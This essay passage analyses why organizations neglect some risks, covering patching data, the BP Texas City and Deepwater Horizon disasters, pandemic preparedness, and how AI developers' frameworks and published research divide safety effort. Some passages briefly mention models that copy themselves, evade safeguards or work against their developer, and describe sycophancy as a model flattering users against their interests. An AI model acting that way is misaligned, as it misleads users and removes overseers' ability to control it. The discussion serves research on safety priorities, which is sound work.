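Finding and patching every vulnerable machine is hard, even if installing one patch is easy, and an attacker needs only one machine that the security team missed. This is a good answer to the charge that security teams ignore simple repairs. Suppose a company has 100 vulnerable machines, and each has an independent 5% chance of letting an attacker in during the year. The chance of at least one break-in is 99%. Patching 50 machines reduces it only to 92%, and patching 90 still leaves it at 40%. The first 90 patches remove about 59 percentage points of risk and the last ten remove about 40, so each of the last ten removes about six times as much on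 average.

Under these assumptions, patching each additional machine brings more benefit as the work nears completion. A company that always puts its effort into whichever next step looks best might therefore stop patching too early. The last machines are also likely to be the hardest to patch, because they include the ones that nobody has listed.

Verizon's data suggests that the growing workload is a large part of the problem. Organizations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. But the median organization also had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. In a dataset that counts every affected machine separately, the number of cases rose from 296 million to 527 million. Organizations fixed about 65% of these cases within 28 days, down from 73% the year before, even though the number of repairs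 they made in that time rose from roughly 216 million to 343 million.

Neglect is still part of the explanation. About 9% of the cases in 2025 seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. Some of these may be machines that companies can't safely interrupt, but Verizon's data doesn't distinguish them from forgotten machines.

When a team can't patch every flaw, recent attacks are a good guide to which ones to patch. Verizon followed about 1,000 flaws for six years and found that the longer a flaw had gone without an attack, the less likely attackers were to use it in the next 30 days. After about a year without one, attackers were no more likely to use it than a flaw with no known attacks. A recent attack shows that somebody has working tools and is using them, whereas a nearby hurricane gave managers almost no information about next year's weather.

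### The case for preparing for rare attacks

In a count of breaches, a stolen mailing list and a national emergency are one case each. In September 2025, a ransomware attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. Verizon puts the damage at £1.9 billion, equal to about 22,000 average claims at Coalition. Security budgets based on the number of incidents would give too little weight to losses this large.

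Spies are also harder to detect than ordinary criminals. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders overall went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but those engaged in espionage went unnoticed for a median of 122. Some attackers stayed for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their activity logs after 90. Sophisticated attacks may therefore be more common than breach reports show, and a company that waits for evidence of them before paying for better detection may never find any.

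An attack method can also be rare because companies already spend money to stop it. Kutscher (2026), who announced Mandiant's findings, attributes the decline of email phishing partly to better automatic filters. A company that cut its filters because phishing now starts only 6% of intrusions would probably see more phishing.

None of this justifies protecting a remote login with only a password. The rare and catastrophic Change Healthcare breach began with that routine failure, so one cheap control could have protected against both everyday theft and an enormous loss. Spending on advanced detection makes more sense once a company has secured the easy ways in, or if it holds secrets that a government would work hard to steal.

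### AI-assisted discovery of flaws in 2026

Until recently, finding a new flaw in well-tested software usually took expertise that few people had, which helped keep zero-days rare. In 2026, AI systems began finding zero-days in large numbers. Verizon updated its report in the spring to warn companies to expect a wave of patches, and advised them to list the systems they expose to the internet and to expose as few as possible.

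The first bottleneck was handling the reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes reports of flaws increasing faster than people could check and fix them. Some programs that paid outsiders for such reports closed because of the backlog, including one for cURL, a widely used software tool. Fixing flaws takes even longer. Verizon found that, for the three most widespread categories of flaw, developers typically took six to seven months to correct half of those found in their code. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) argues that AI could find flaws faster than companies can patch them. Tenable sells tools for managing flaws, but patching figures from before the surge also support its argument.

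The breach statistics can't yet show the effect, because Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December. Earlier misuse of AI was mostly conventional. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques they sought help with were rare. Kutscher likewise concluded that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organizational failures.

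Dividing attacks into simple, common ones and sophisticated, rare ones is less useful when AI makes software flaws easier to find. If many criminals can obtain zero-days, which are flaws that don't yet have a patch, even a company that installs every patch the day it appears will be exposed more often. It then becomes more valuable to have controls that don't depend on knowing the flaw in advance, such as removing unnecessary systems from the internet, limiting what each account can reach and keeping backups where an intruder can't delete them. Developers can also use AI to find and fix flaws before they release their software, which would reduce the number of patches everyone else has to install.

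## When do organizations neglect the rare catastrophe instead?

Security teams see attacks every day, but an oil refinery can run for years without an explosion while its workers regularly slip, burn their hands and crash company trucks. Before two of the best-documented disasters in the oil industry, managers spent too much on preventing slips and too little on preventing explosions. We would expect the reverse if organizations generally favored dramatic risks.

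Engineers distinguish *personal safety*, the prevention of everyday injuries, from *process safety*, the prevention of rare, large fires, explosions and releases of hazardous material. Process safety depends on sound pipes, working alarms and well-designed equipment.

### The refinery with a "best ever" injury rate

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. Shortly after 1 p.m., the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control screen showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. An idling pickup truck probably ignited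 the vapor. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the base of the stack.

The explosion was vivid, but the faults behind it were simple and mundane, like an unpatched server. Managers knew before the startup that the tower's level transmitter, sight glass and a pressure valve weren't working properly, but nobody repaired them. In more than three-quarters of the startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range that the transmitter could measure, and operators hadn't reported it.

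In July 2004, the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining business that their injury rate was the "best ever". Meanwhile, process safety was getting worse. Leaks of oil, gas or chemicals from the equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP had set up at the Chemical Safety Board's urging. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, but the refinery warned in its own safety plan that staff were afraid to report incidents.

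Three workers also died in accidents at the refinery in 2004. BP's executives considered intervening but decided not to because the injury rate had improved. The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety at all five of its American refineries.

That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because many people at the refinery knew about the danger. A 2002 study, which BP shared with executives in London, warned that a major accident was possible. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 found an exceptional degree of fear of a catastrophe. A safety plan written eight days before the explosion predicted that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

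Maintenance spending at the refinery had also fallen, by 41% between 1992 and 1999. BP's refining executives then ordered a further 25% budget cut for 2005, and the site's manager won back less than half of it. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that years of cost-cutting had left the refinery vulnerable. The Baker panel, which had no mandate to determine the accident's causes, didn't find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety to cut costs.

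An industry comparison gave BP's executives an argument for the cuts, because it showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries. But maintenance spending rose 33% in 2003 and 2004, and much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. This is the firefighting that Repenning and Sterman described, and a refinery caught in it can spend more than its competitors and still be in worse condition.

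### What managers were paid to improve

Half of the refinery's bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the bonus was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. The Chemical Safety Board points out that this rate excludes deaths, so the 15 deaths in March 2005 would not have raised it.

Injury rates are a practical basis for bonuses because they respond quickly to safety work. At a plant with 20 injuries a year, a program that halves them will probably show results within a year or two. A bonus for avoiding explosions would reward careful and careless managers almost equally, because most managers in both groups would never have an explosion during their tenure.

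But this doesn't explain why managers neglected the leaks, which were as easy to count as injuries. By 2004, the refinery was recording more than one leak a day. BP's central safety staff told a committee of the board in 2003 that they would track leaks and overdue equipment inspections across the company, but their report the next year included neither figure. Managers also combined the results of different refineries when they reported them to their superiors, so top executives could not easily see that one refinery was getting worse.

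Changes in another of the refinery's measures suggest that bonuses mattered. In 2002, staff completed on schedule 95% of the repairs and other corrective actions that process safety reviews called for. Managers dropped this on-time completion rate from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 it was 79%. The refinery's process safety manager linked the decline to the change in the formula. Budget pressure could have contributed, but the result fits the theory that people neglect duties their pay doesn't reward.

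Once its managers had a strong reason to act, the refinery cut its overdue inspections from 1,788 in 2004 to 133 in 2005, although the number had risen again to 319 by July 2006.

### Does preventing small injuries prevent explosions?

A theory also encouraged managers to trust the injury rate. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many managers concluded that a company could prevent disasters by reducing the small accidents at the bottom.

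That works only if small and large accidents have the same causes, and slips and explosions mostly don't. Handrails, gloves and seat belts prevent everyday injuries but don't stop a corroded pipe from bursting. In 2004, the Texas City refinery recorded 48,000 observations of people at work under a program to correct unsafe behavior, but the program didn't usually cover equipment or other parts of process safety.

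The theory has problems even for injuries to individual workers. Researchers have struggled to reproduce Heinrich's ratio, and *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same*, a study of construction injuries, cites very strong evidence that the ratio isn't fixed. Krause, of the safety consultancy BST, gave The Safety Mag the example of two workers with the same bruise. One fell off a railcar and could have died, while the other bumped into a colleague in a hallway. A company can't distinguish these accidents by counting bruises.

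*Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* compares 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious non-fatal ones and reports that the two groups differed in type and causes. That supports Heinrich's critics, but 20 fatal accidents is a small sample, and the study includes no minor injuries.

Other evidence supports Heinrich. At American mines, less severe incidents help predict deaths at the same mine the following year. This makes sense if a poorly run mine has more accidents of every kind, or if the same vehicles and machines cause both bruises and deaths. But a mine that prevented bruises by handing out better gloves would not necessarily have fewer deaths. An injury rate also becomes a worse predictor once people's pay depends on it, because they can lower it by not reporting injuries.

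Belief in the triangle could make managers resist evidence about serious hazards. Taubitz, global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, noticed that the hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with those that caused sprains. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he said that senior managers' belief in the triangle was "a huge barrier" to convincing them.

### Deepwater Horizon

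On April 20, 2010, five years after the Texas City disaster, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling company Transocean, and caused the largest spill in the history of offshore drilling.

Both companies had again concentrated on personal safety. An investigator explained in Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012) that Transocean judged its safety performance mainly by two measures, one of them its rate of recordable incidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that BP's individual performance plans lacked measures of process safety and that Transocean's bonuses gave process safety too little weight, although Transocean had recognized that it needed to measure it.

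Before the spill, BP and Transocean also had near misses that held useful lessons, including one in December 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). When investigators presented their early findings, Transocean said it was gratified they had recognized its "ongoing commitment to personal safety". BP said it had made substantial changes since the accident.

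Investigators studied Texas City and Deepwater Horizon because they exploded. Many other companies also relied on injury rates, as the Baker panel acknowledged, and most of their plants did not explode. We therefore can't infer from the two disasters how much relying on injury rates raises the risk of an explosion. But they are strong evidence against a general bias toward dramatic risks, because in both cases managers neglected the dramatic risk.

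### How drug makers learn and forget

In 2000, before Texas City, BP had three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland. The company afterwards told British regulators that injury rates could "provide a false sense of security". In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) offer an explanation for why companies forget such lessons.

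One theory, developed from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, is that a serious error pushes an organization toward safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency or innovation. The effect then weakens, other goals take over again, and the organization becomes more likely to make another serious error.

Researchers tested the theory on 146 companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*. After a serious error with a drug, companies ran larger clinical trials and published more articles about the results. The effect on safety faded over time.

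Proposed explanations for the fading include staff turnover, new leaders and complacency after a long quiet period. Public pressure also weakens as news coverage declines, and new products and cost cuts start to seem more urgent.

The initial response is easier to justify than that of the managers who hoarded cash after a hurricane missed them, because a company's own error is evidence about its methods. The later decline is harder to interpret, because a company that has fixed a flaw in how it tests drugs may reasonably give it less attention. Trial sizes and publications measure effort rather than harm, and regulators may have demanded some of the larger trials.

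Polidoro argues in Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* that a period without serious errors doesn't justify paying less attention to safety. For very rare disasters, he is nearly right, because a long quiet period is likely whether or not safety has slipped. For more common errors, a quiet decade is real evidence of improvement. Polidoro also accepts that companies have to compromise between their goals and can't always put safety first.

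### What decides which risk an organization neglects?

Four conditions seem to matter most: how recently a disaster happened, whether the organization measures the risk and rewards people for reducing it, who would be blamed for a failure, and whether an outside body demands action.

A recent disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for an organization to take a catastrophic risk seriously. Organizations worked hard to fix the year 2000 bug although no such disaster had ever happened. The Texas City refinery had three major accidents in 2004 and still neglected process safety. Its managers responded mostly by training nearly all employees in safe behavior and punishing people who broke the rules. The accidents increased the overall safety effort, but the effort went toward personal safety, which managers already measured and rewarded.

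Ideas about blame also pushed safety effort in this direction. As early as 2001, the refinery's managers blamed unsafe acts for 90% of its injuries, which made training and discipline look like the natural remedy. They had less reason to fear blame for decaying equipment because leaders changed so often. Consultants who surveyed the staff reported that managers found it more acceptable to put off spending on equipment when the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". With the year 2000 bug, by contrast, everyone knew when the failure might happen and who would be in charge.

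Outside pressure helps only if it concerns the right risk. Before 2000, auditors asked companies to certify that their critical computer systems would work. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates and did very few full process safety inspections. This reinforced the refinery's existing priorities. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 willful violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in OSHA's history.

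The Chemical Safety Board can't fine anyone, but it tracks whether companies, regulators and industry groups follow its recommendations. By 2025, it had successfully closed 25 of the 26 it made after Texas City, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). Progress was slower offshore. Six years after the Macondo blowout, the Board still found a culture of "minimal regulatory compliance" in the Gulf of Mexico, according to ISHN's *CSB* (2016).

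These conditions explain which risks get effort, but not whether the effort is worth its cost. All four would have led to more spending on counterterrorism after September 11, though some of that money may have done more good elsewhere. The conditions fit the disasters above partly because they were drawn from those disasters, so they need testing on another case.

### Pandemic preparedness before 2020

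Pandemics were a vivid risk long before COVID-19. They appeared in popular films, and in 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security based its planning on 15 emergencies that included an influenza pandemic. Yet many rich countries ran short of masks and tests in early 2020.

Recent experience mattered, as the drug company study would suggest. In 2015, an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that it could authorize new tests quickly in an emergency. It authorized its first COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020, about two weeks after the country's first case. American authorities didn't let most outside laboratories use their own tests until the end of February.

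In the United States, concern about pandemics had risen and faded. In 2005, when bird flu was spreading in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare. The national stockpile handed out tens of millions of protective masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but the government never fully replaced them. The officials who put off buying masks were unlikely to still be in office when the country needed the masks, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters don't reward preparedness.

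Measuring preparedness didn't solve the problem. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for preparedness and the United Kingdom second. President Donald Trump held up the ranking at a press conference in February 2020 as evidence that the United States was ready. Leaders could take reassurance from the index, as they could from the injury rate at Texas City, but both were poor guides to how the system would perform under strain.

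Outside pressure was also weak. An international agreement required countries to build systems for detecting and containing outbreaks, but the World Health Organization relied on governments to assess their own progress and could not punish those that fell behind. Most countries missed the original 2012 deadline.

Taiwan's example suggests that a country can stay prepared long after a disaster. The respiratory disease SARS killed dozens of people in both Taiwan and Canada in 2003. Taiwan set up a permanent command center for epidemics the following year and used it against COVID-19 at the start of 2020. Canada also reformed its public health system after SARS, but in 2019 its government threw away about two million expired masks from its emergency stockpile without replacing them.

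## Where does AI developers' safety effort go?

Managers at the Texas City refinery measured and rewarded the prevention of everyday injuries while the danger of an explosion grew. AI developers' written safety policies, by contrast, are mostly about catastrophes and contain very little about everyday failures. But published research on AI safety, the other large public record of safety work, includes very little that deals directly with catastrophe.

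### What frontier safety frameworks cover

Developers that publish a frontier safety framework use tests to decide when a model needs the promised safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-testing organization METR, lists other features these policies share, including conditions for halting development, a schedule for the tests, and a commitment not to test models in ways that underestimate what they can do.

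Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, observe that developers' safety frameworks focus on the same three dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most have no threshold that would trigger safeguards if a model disadvantaged Black applicants in housing or hiring. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory ethics committee review. The Canadian developer Cohere's framework covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

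OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks most closely. The capability must plausibly lead to harm that is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and tests must be able to measure capabilities closely linked to that harm. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Harm is new if nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Three kinds of capability met the criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research.

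Everyday risks almost always fail these criteria. A hiring model that scores one group slightly too low might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in total, so it could meet the severity criterion. But it would fail other criteria because human recruiters were producing the same outcome long before 2021, the harm builds up slowly, and a company can correct the scores.

OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the list affects what senior people at the company spend time on. Before OpenAI releases a model that the framework covers, staff test it for the tracked capabilities and report the results to a group of company leaders. A board committee oversees the decisions. In Ocasio's terms, this process guarantees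 the tracked risks a place on the agenda, while other risks reach the same people only if somebody raises them.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

An earlier trial version of the framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in the April 2025 revision, saying that it didn't meet the company's criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through measures including restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

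According to Fortune (2025), the revision divided AI safety and security experts. Some welcomed its clearer risk categories and stronger emphasis on emerging threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

Vividness can't be what decides which risks stay on OpenAI's list. The change kept killer viruses and dropped slanted conversations, which is consistent with a preference for dramatic risks. But OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, which are among the most vivid risks, to a second list for dangers that it studies but doesn't yet measure before each major release.

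OpenAI gave two reasons for reclassifying the risk from nuclear weapons. The first is that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, so OpenAI can't test for the danger properly. The second is that anyone building a bomb would still need fissile material and specialized equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. The second reason is a good one under the marginal rule, because blocking a model's answers removes little risk if the main obstacle is getting the material and equipment. The first is less reassuring, because the risk could be just as large even if OpenAI can't measure it.

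OpenAI was still using the framework in the fall of 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, published that September, announced the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has the same priorities. It describes how the company contains models during research, monitors them when employees use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release.

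### How the law directs attention

OpenAI's published risk categories again include persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document is meant to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

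Manipulation is on the list, but OpenAI does not yet treat it the same way as the other three risks. For those, it estimates the severity and probability of harm and sorts models into tiers by capability. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, because each post in an influence campaign can look innocent on its own. However, OpenAI has published tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too.

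The definition of serious risk matters as much as the list. As OpenAI words it, systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". This threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, but the words "single incident" still exclude most mundane harm. If a model's bad medical advice contributed to 500 deaths a year, each in a different household, the total would be about ten times the threshold, but no single incident would come close to it. Similarly, a fraud that cost ten million people $200 each would exceed the $1 billion threshold only in total.

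OpenAI's definition doesn't exclude other kinds of severe harm, but these are the only numbers in it. A compliance officer's duty to consider one large incident is therefore more precise than the duty to consider 500 small ones. OpenAI has also committed to reassessing the document at least once a year, deciding every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and reporting certain incidents to the authorities.

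These rules are only part of the law that developers face. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that developers are likely to prioritize discrimination, hate speech and illegal content because regulations already cover them. Frontier AI laws may therefore add a duty to prevent catastrophes without weakening older duties to prevent everyday harm. But these laws help explain why safety frameworks contain so little about everyday failures.

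### Four counts of research papers

Frameworks describe what developers promise to do. To find out what researchers actually work on, several teams have counted papers.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only research on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, so it can't show whether the companies neglected smaller harms. Even so, few of the papers tackled a particular catastrophe. The largest share, 39%, was about better ways to train models on human feedback. Another 24% was about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and 13% was about making models reliable on unusual inputs. Only 11% tested for dangerous capabilities, and no paper was mainly about controlling a model that might be working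 against its developer.

Delaney and colleagues think commercial incentives explain part of this pattern. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their developers.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) measured how much research dealt with AI in use. They gathered papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight high-stakes areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and factual errors. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half a paper. By this count, 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6%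 of the universities' output) dealt with the high-stakes areas.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also used keywords, but searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences. They were interested in harm to users' minds, such as losing a skill by relying on AI or becoming addicted to a chatbot. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found 10 on cognitive and mental health. None was about losing skills, and they found only two on addiction. The most common safety topics were misinformation and factual accuracy, followed by discrimination and hate speech. Papers on malicious users and on violent, sexual or illegal content were much less common.

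The researchers found similar priorities in the technical documents that developers had published since 2022 for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Developers had paid attention to discrimination and hate speech from the beginning. Weapons and cyberattacks became more prominent in the last two years, while addiction and loss of skills received little attention throughout. The search included any mention of a topic, however brief, so it doesn't measure how much work developers did on each one.

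Silva and Oduro covered the most papers, 69,290 from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract, which classed 2,182 as mainly about AI safety and 4,226 as mainly about AI ethics. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it passed the number of ethics papers for the first time. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while 72% were about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

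Silva and Oduro tested whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 abstracts, only 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions put most work on social bias under ethics rather than safety. They therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, and only 3 described the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others were about harm that safety measures had caused, such as toxic-language filters that worked badly for speakers of African American English.

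### Why the counts seem to conflict

The three studies' results can all be true, because each team searched different papers and meant something different by safety. A critic could cite Strauss and colleagues to show that researchers ignore everyday harm, Silva and Oduro to show that researchers ignore catastrophe, or Chalkidis and Søgaard to show that discrimination and wrong answers crowd out everything else.

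| Count | Papers searched | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 papers on large-scale risks from three companies, 2022 to July 2024 | Read titles and abstracts | 11% tested for dangerous capabilities |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Keywords | 4% (companies) and 6% (universities) on high-stakes uses |
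| Chalkidis and Søgaard | About 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 | Keywords | 10 papers on cognitive and mental health |
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Language model | 28 papers directly on catastrophic risks |

The 4% figure is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues also report how many of the papers in each area they classed as safety research. Combining those figures suggests that the high-stakes areas made up about a sixth of the safety papers from the companies and universities together. That sixth excludes most research on bias, because bias was not one of the eight areas. The keyword search may have missed other papers too. The keywords listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could have overlooked a study of patients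 that used none of them.

The 28 papers are 1.3% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro collected, but 0.04% of all the papers they collected. Chalkidis and Søgaard's 10 papers are 0.06% of all of theirs. So papers that directly address catastrophe and papers on users' mental health are about equally rare at the main AI conferences, though the two teams covered different years and sorted papers differently.

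How a study defines safety matters just as much. Silva and Oduro counted work as safety only if it dealt with misalignment, misuse or loss of control in highly capable systems, a narrow definition they chose to match the one in developers' frameworks. They usually classed a paper on racial bias in chatbots as ethics, but Chalkidis and Søgaard would have counted it as safety. If we count both safety and ethics papers, discrimination is not neglected. The papers Silva and Oduro classed as ethics include 1,778 on fairness and discrimination, more than 60 times as many as the 28 on catastrophic risks.

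That comparison understates catastrophe research. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main topic, so a method for detecting lies inside a model may have counted as interpretability rather than deception. Much of the 72% could help both to prevent a catastrophe and to explain a wrong answer. The 28 papers are therefore closer to a minimum than to a full count of relevant work. The number is also so small that a few dozen misread abstracts could double it. When a second language model disagreed with the first, a human reviewer agreed with the first in 73% of cases.

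### Does research follow what can be measured on a model?

Researchers may mostly study what they can measure on a model without observing its users or waiting for a disaster. Both everyday harm and catastrophe would then get little attention for the same reason. Chalkidis and Søgaard give a version of this idea, which they call tangibility, as one of five explanations for the pattern they found. They mean that some threats appear in text or images that a researcher can label. They say all five explanations rest heavily on their own perception.

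Researchers' methods fit this explanation well. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, such as scores on a standard set of questions. Only about 1% studied people, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audited a system. Ethics papers also relied mostly on automated measurements but were about ten times as likely to study people.

Strauss and colleagues' figures for individual topics are also consistent with companies favoring problems that are easier to measure. Factual and coding errors accounted for 1.6% of the companies' papers and 0.8% of the universities', while misinformation accounted for 0.5% and 1.5%. A researcher can quickly check an answer against a reference book, but needs an experiment with people to find out whether a false story changed anyone's mind. However, commercial interest could explain the same difference, because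 customers pay for correct answers.

According to these figures, researchers write many papers about wrong answers and few about weapons. At least for published research, this counts against the usual charge that vividness decides what gets studied. It also matches the measurability theory's prediction for the refund chatbot and the biological weapon.

But measurability doesn't explain why Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers on dangerous-capability tests, which also measure a model, often with questions about biology or computer security. Secrecy is a better explanation. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing details of a defense can help people defeat it, and Chalkidis and Søgaard add that academics often lack the data they would need to study malicious use. Silva and Oduro also left out workshop papers, journals, preprints and the documents developers release with a new model,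 where developers report many of these tests, so the low count doesn't mean that developers do little testing.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. It is also a problem for the theory, because it is fairly easy to measure but received little attention before March 2025. To test for it, a researcher can ask a question, object to the correct answer and see whether the model gives in. Yet Strauss and colleagues found only 6 company papers and 16 university papers on all the behavioral risks they searched for, which included persuasion and addiction as well as sycophancy.

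The choice of conferences also creates part of the pattern. AI conferences mainly publish work on models, while doctors and psychologists publish elsewhere, so a subject can be almost absent from AI conferences and still have researchers working on it. For example, Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks to look at loneliness and emotional dependence. They also cite research on whether doctors who work with AI become worse at colonoscopies.

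The explanation therefore holds in a narrower form. Researchers have published a great deal on some everyday harms, such as biased and inaccurate output, but much less, at least at AI conferences, on harm that can be seen only by observing people over time. Direct work on catastrophe is also rare at these conferences, but much of that seems to be due to secrecy and the way Silva and Oduro sorted papers.

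### What papers can't reveal

Paper counts are a poor measure of a company's total effort. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a developer might keep safety research private because publishing it could help competitors build better models or help foreign governments, or because staff don't want the trouble of writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reporting that the company may have been publishing less for competitive reasons. A falling count can therefore reflect a change in publishing policy alone.

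Paper counts probably understate safety work most for everyday failures. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering content, although developers run filters all the time. They acknowledge that companies also revise their models in response to tests and user feedback. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists company posts about work that paper counts would miss. In October 2026, OpenAI added a report on community safety with new protections for teenagers, and ten days later a post on a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

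Counting papers also gives every paper the same weight, though one may take two people a month and another fifty people a year. Paper counts can't measure how much harm the work prevented, which the marginal rule depends on.

### Staff, spending and computing power

Economic theory suggests that developers will spend too little on preventing catastrophes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that safety research has large upfront costs and that much of the benefit goes to other companies, so each company does less of it than would be best for everyone. Competition for market share makes this worse. For small risks and faulty products, by contrast, Trout thinks liability already gives companies an incentive to take care, and market forces generally add to it. Trout favors a larger role for insurers and works for a company that specializes in insuring AI, but the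 argument that companies underinvest in research that benefits others is standard economics.

If Trout is right, commercial pressure pushes developers toward fixing everyday failures, while their frameworks emphasize vivid risks. The frameworks might then be correcting an imbalance rather than creating one. Testing this would require data on how developers divide staff and money between the two types of risk.

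Public evidence on staffing is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed. Even an undisputed reorganization would be weak evidence about safety effort, because a company can close a team and give its work to others, or keep a team's name and move its best people elsewhere.

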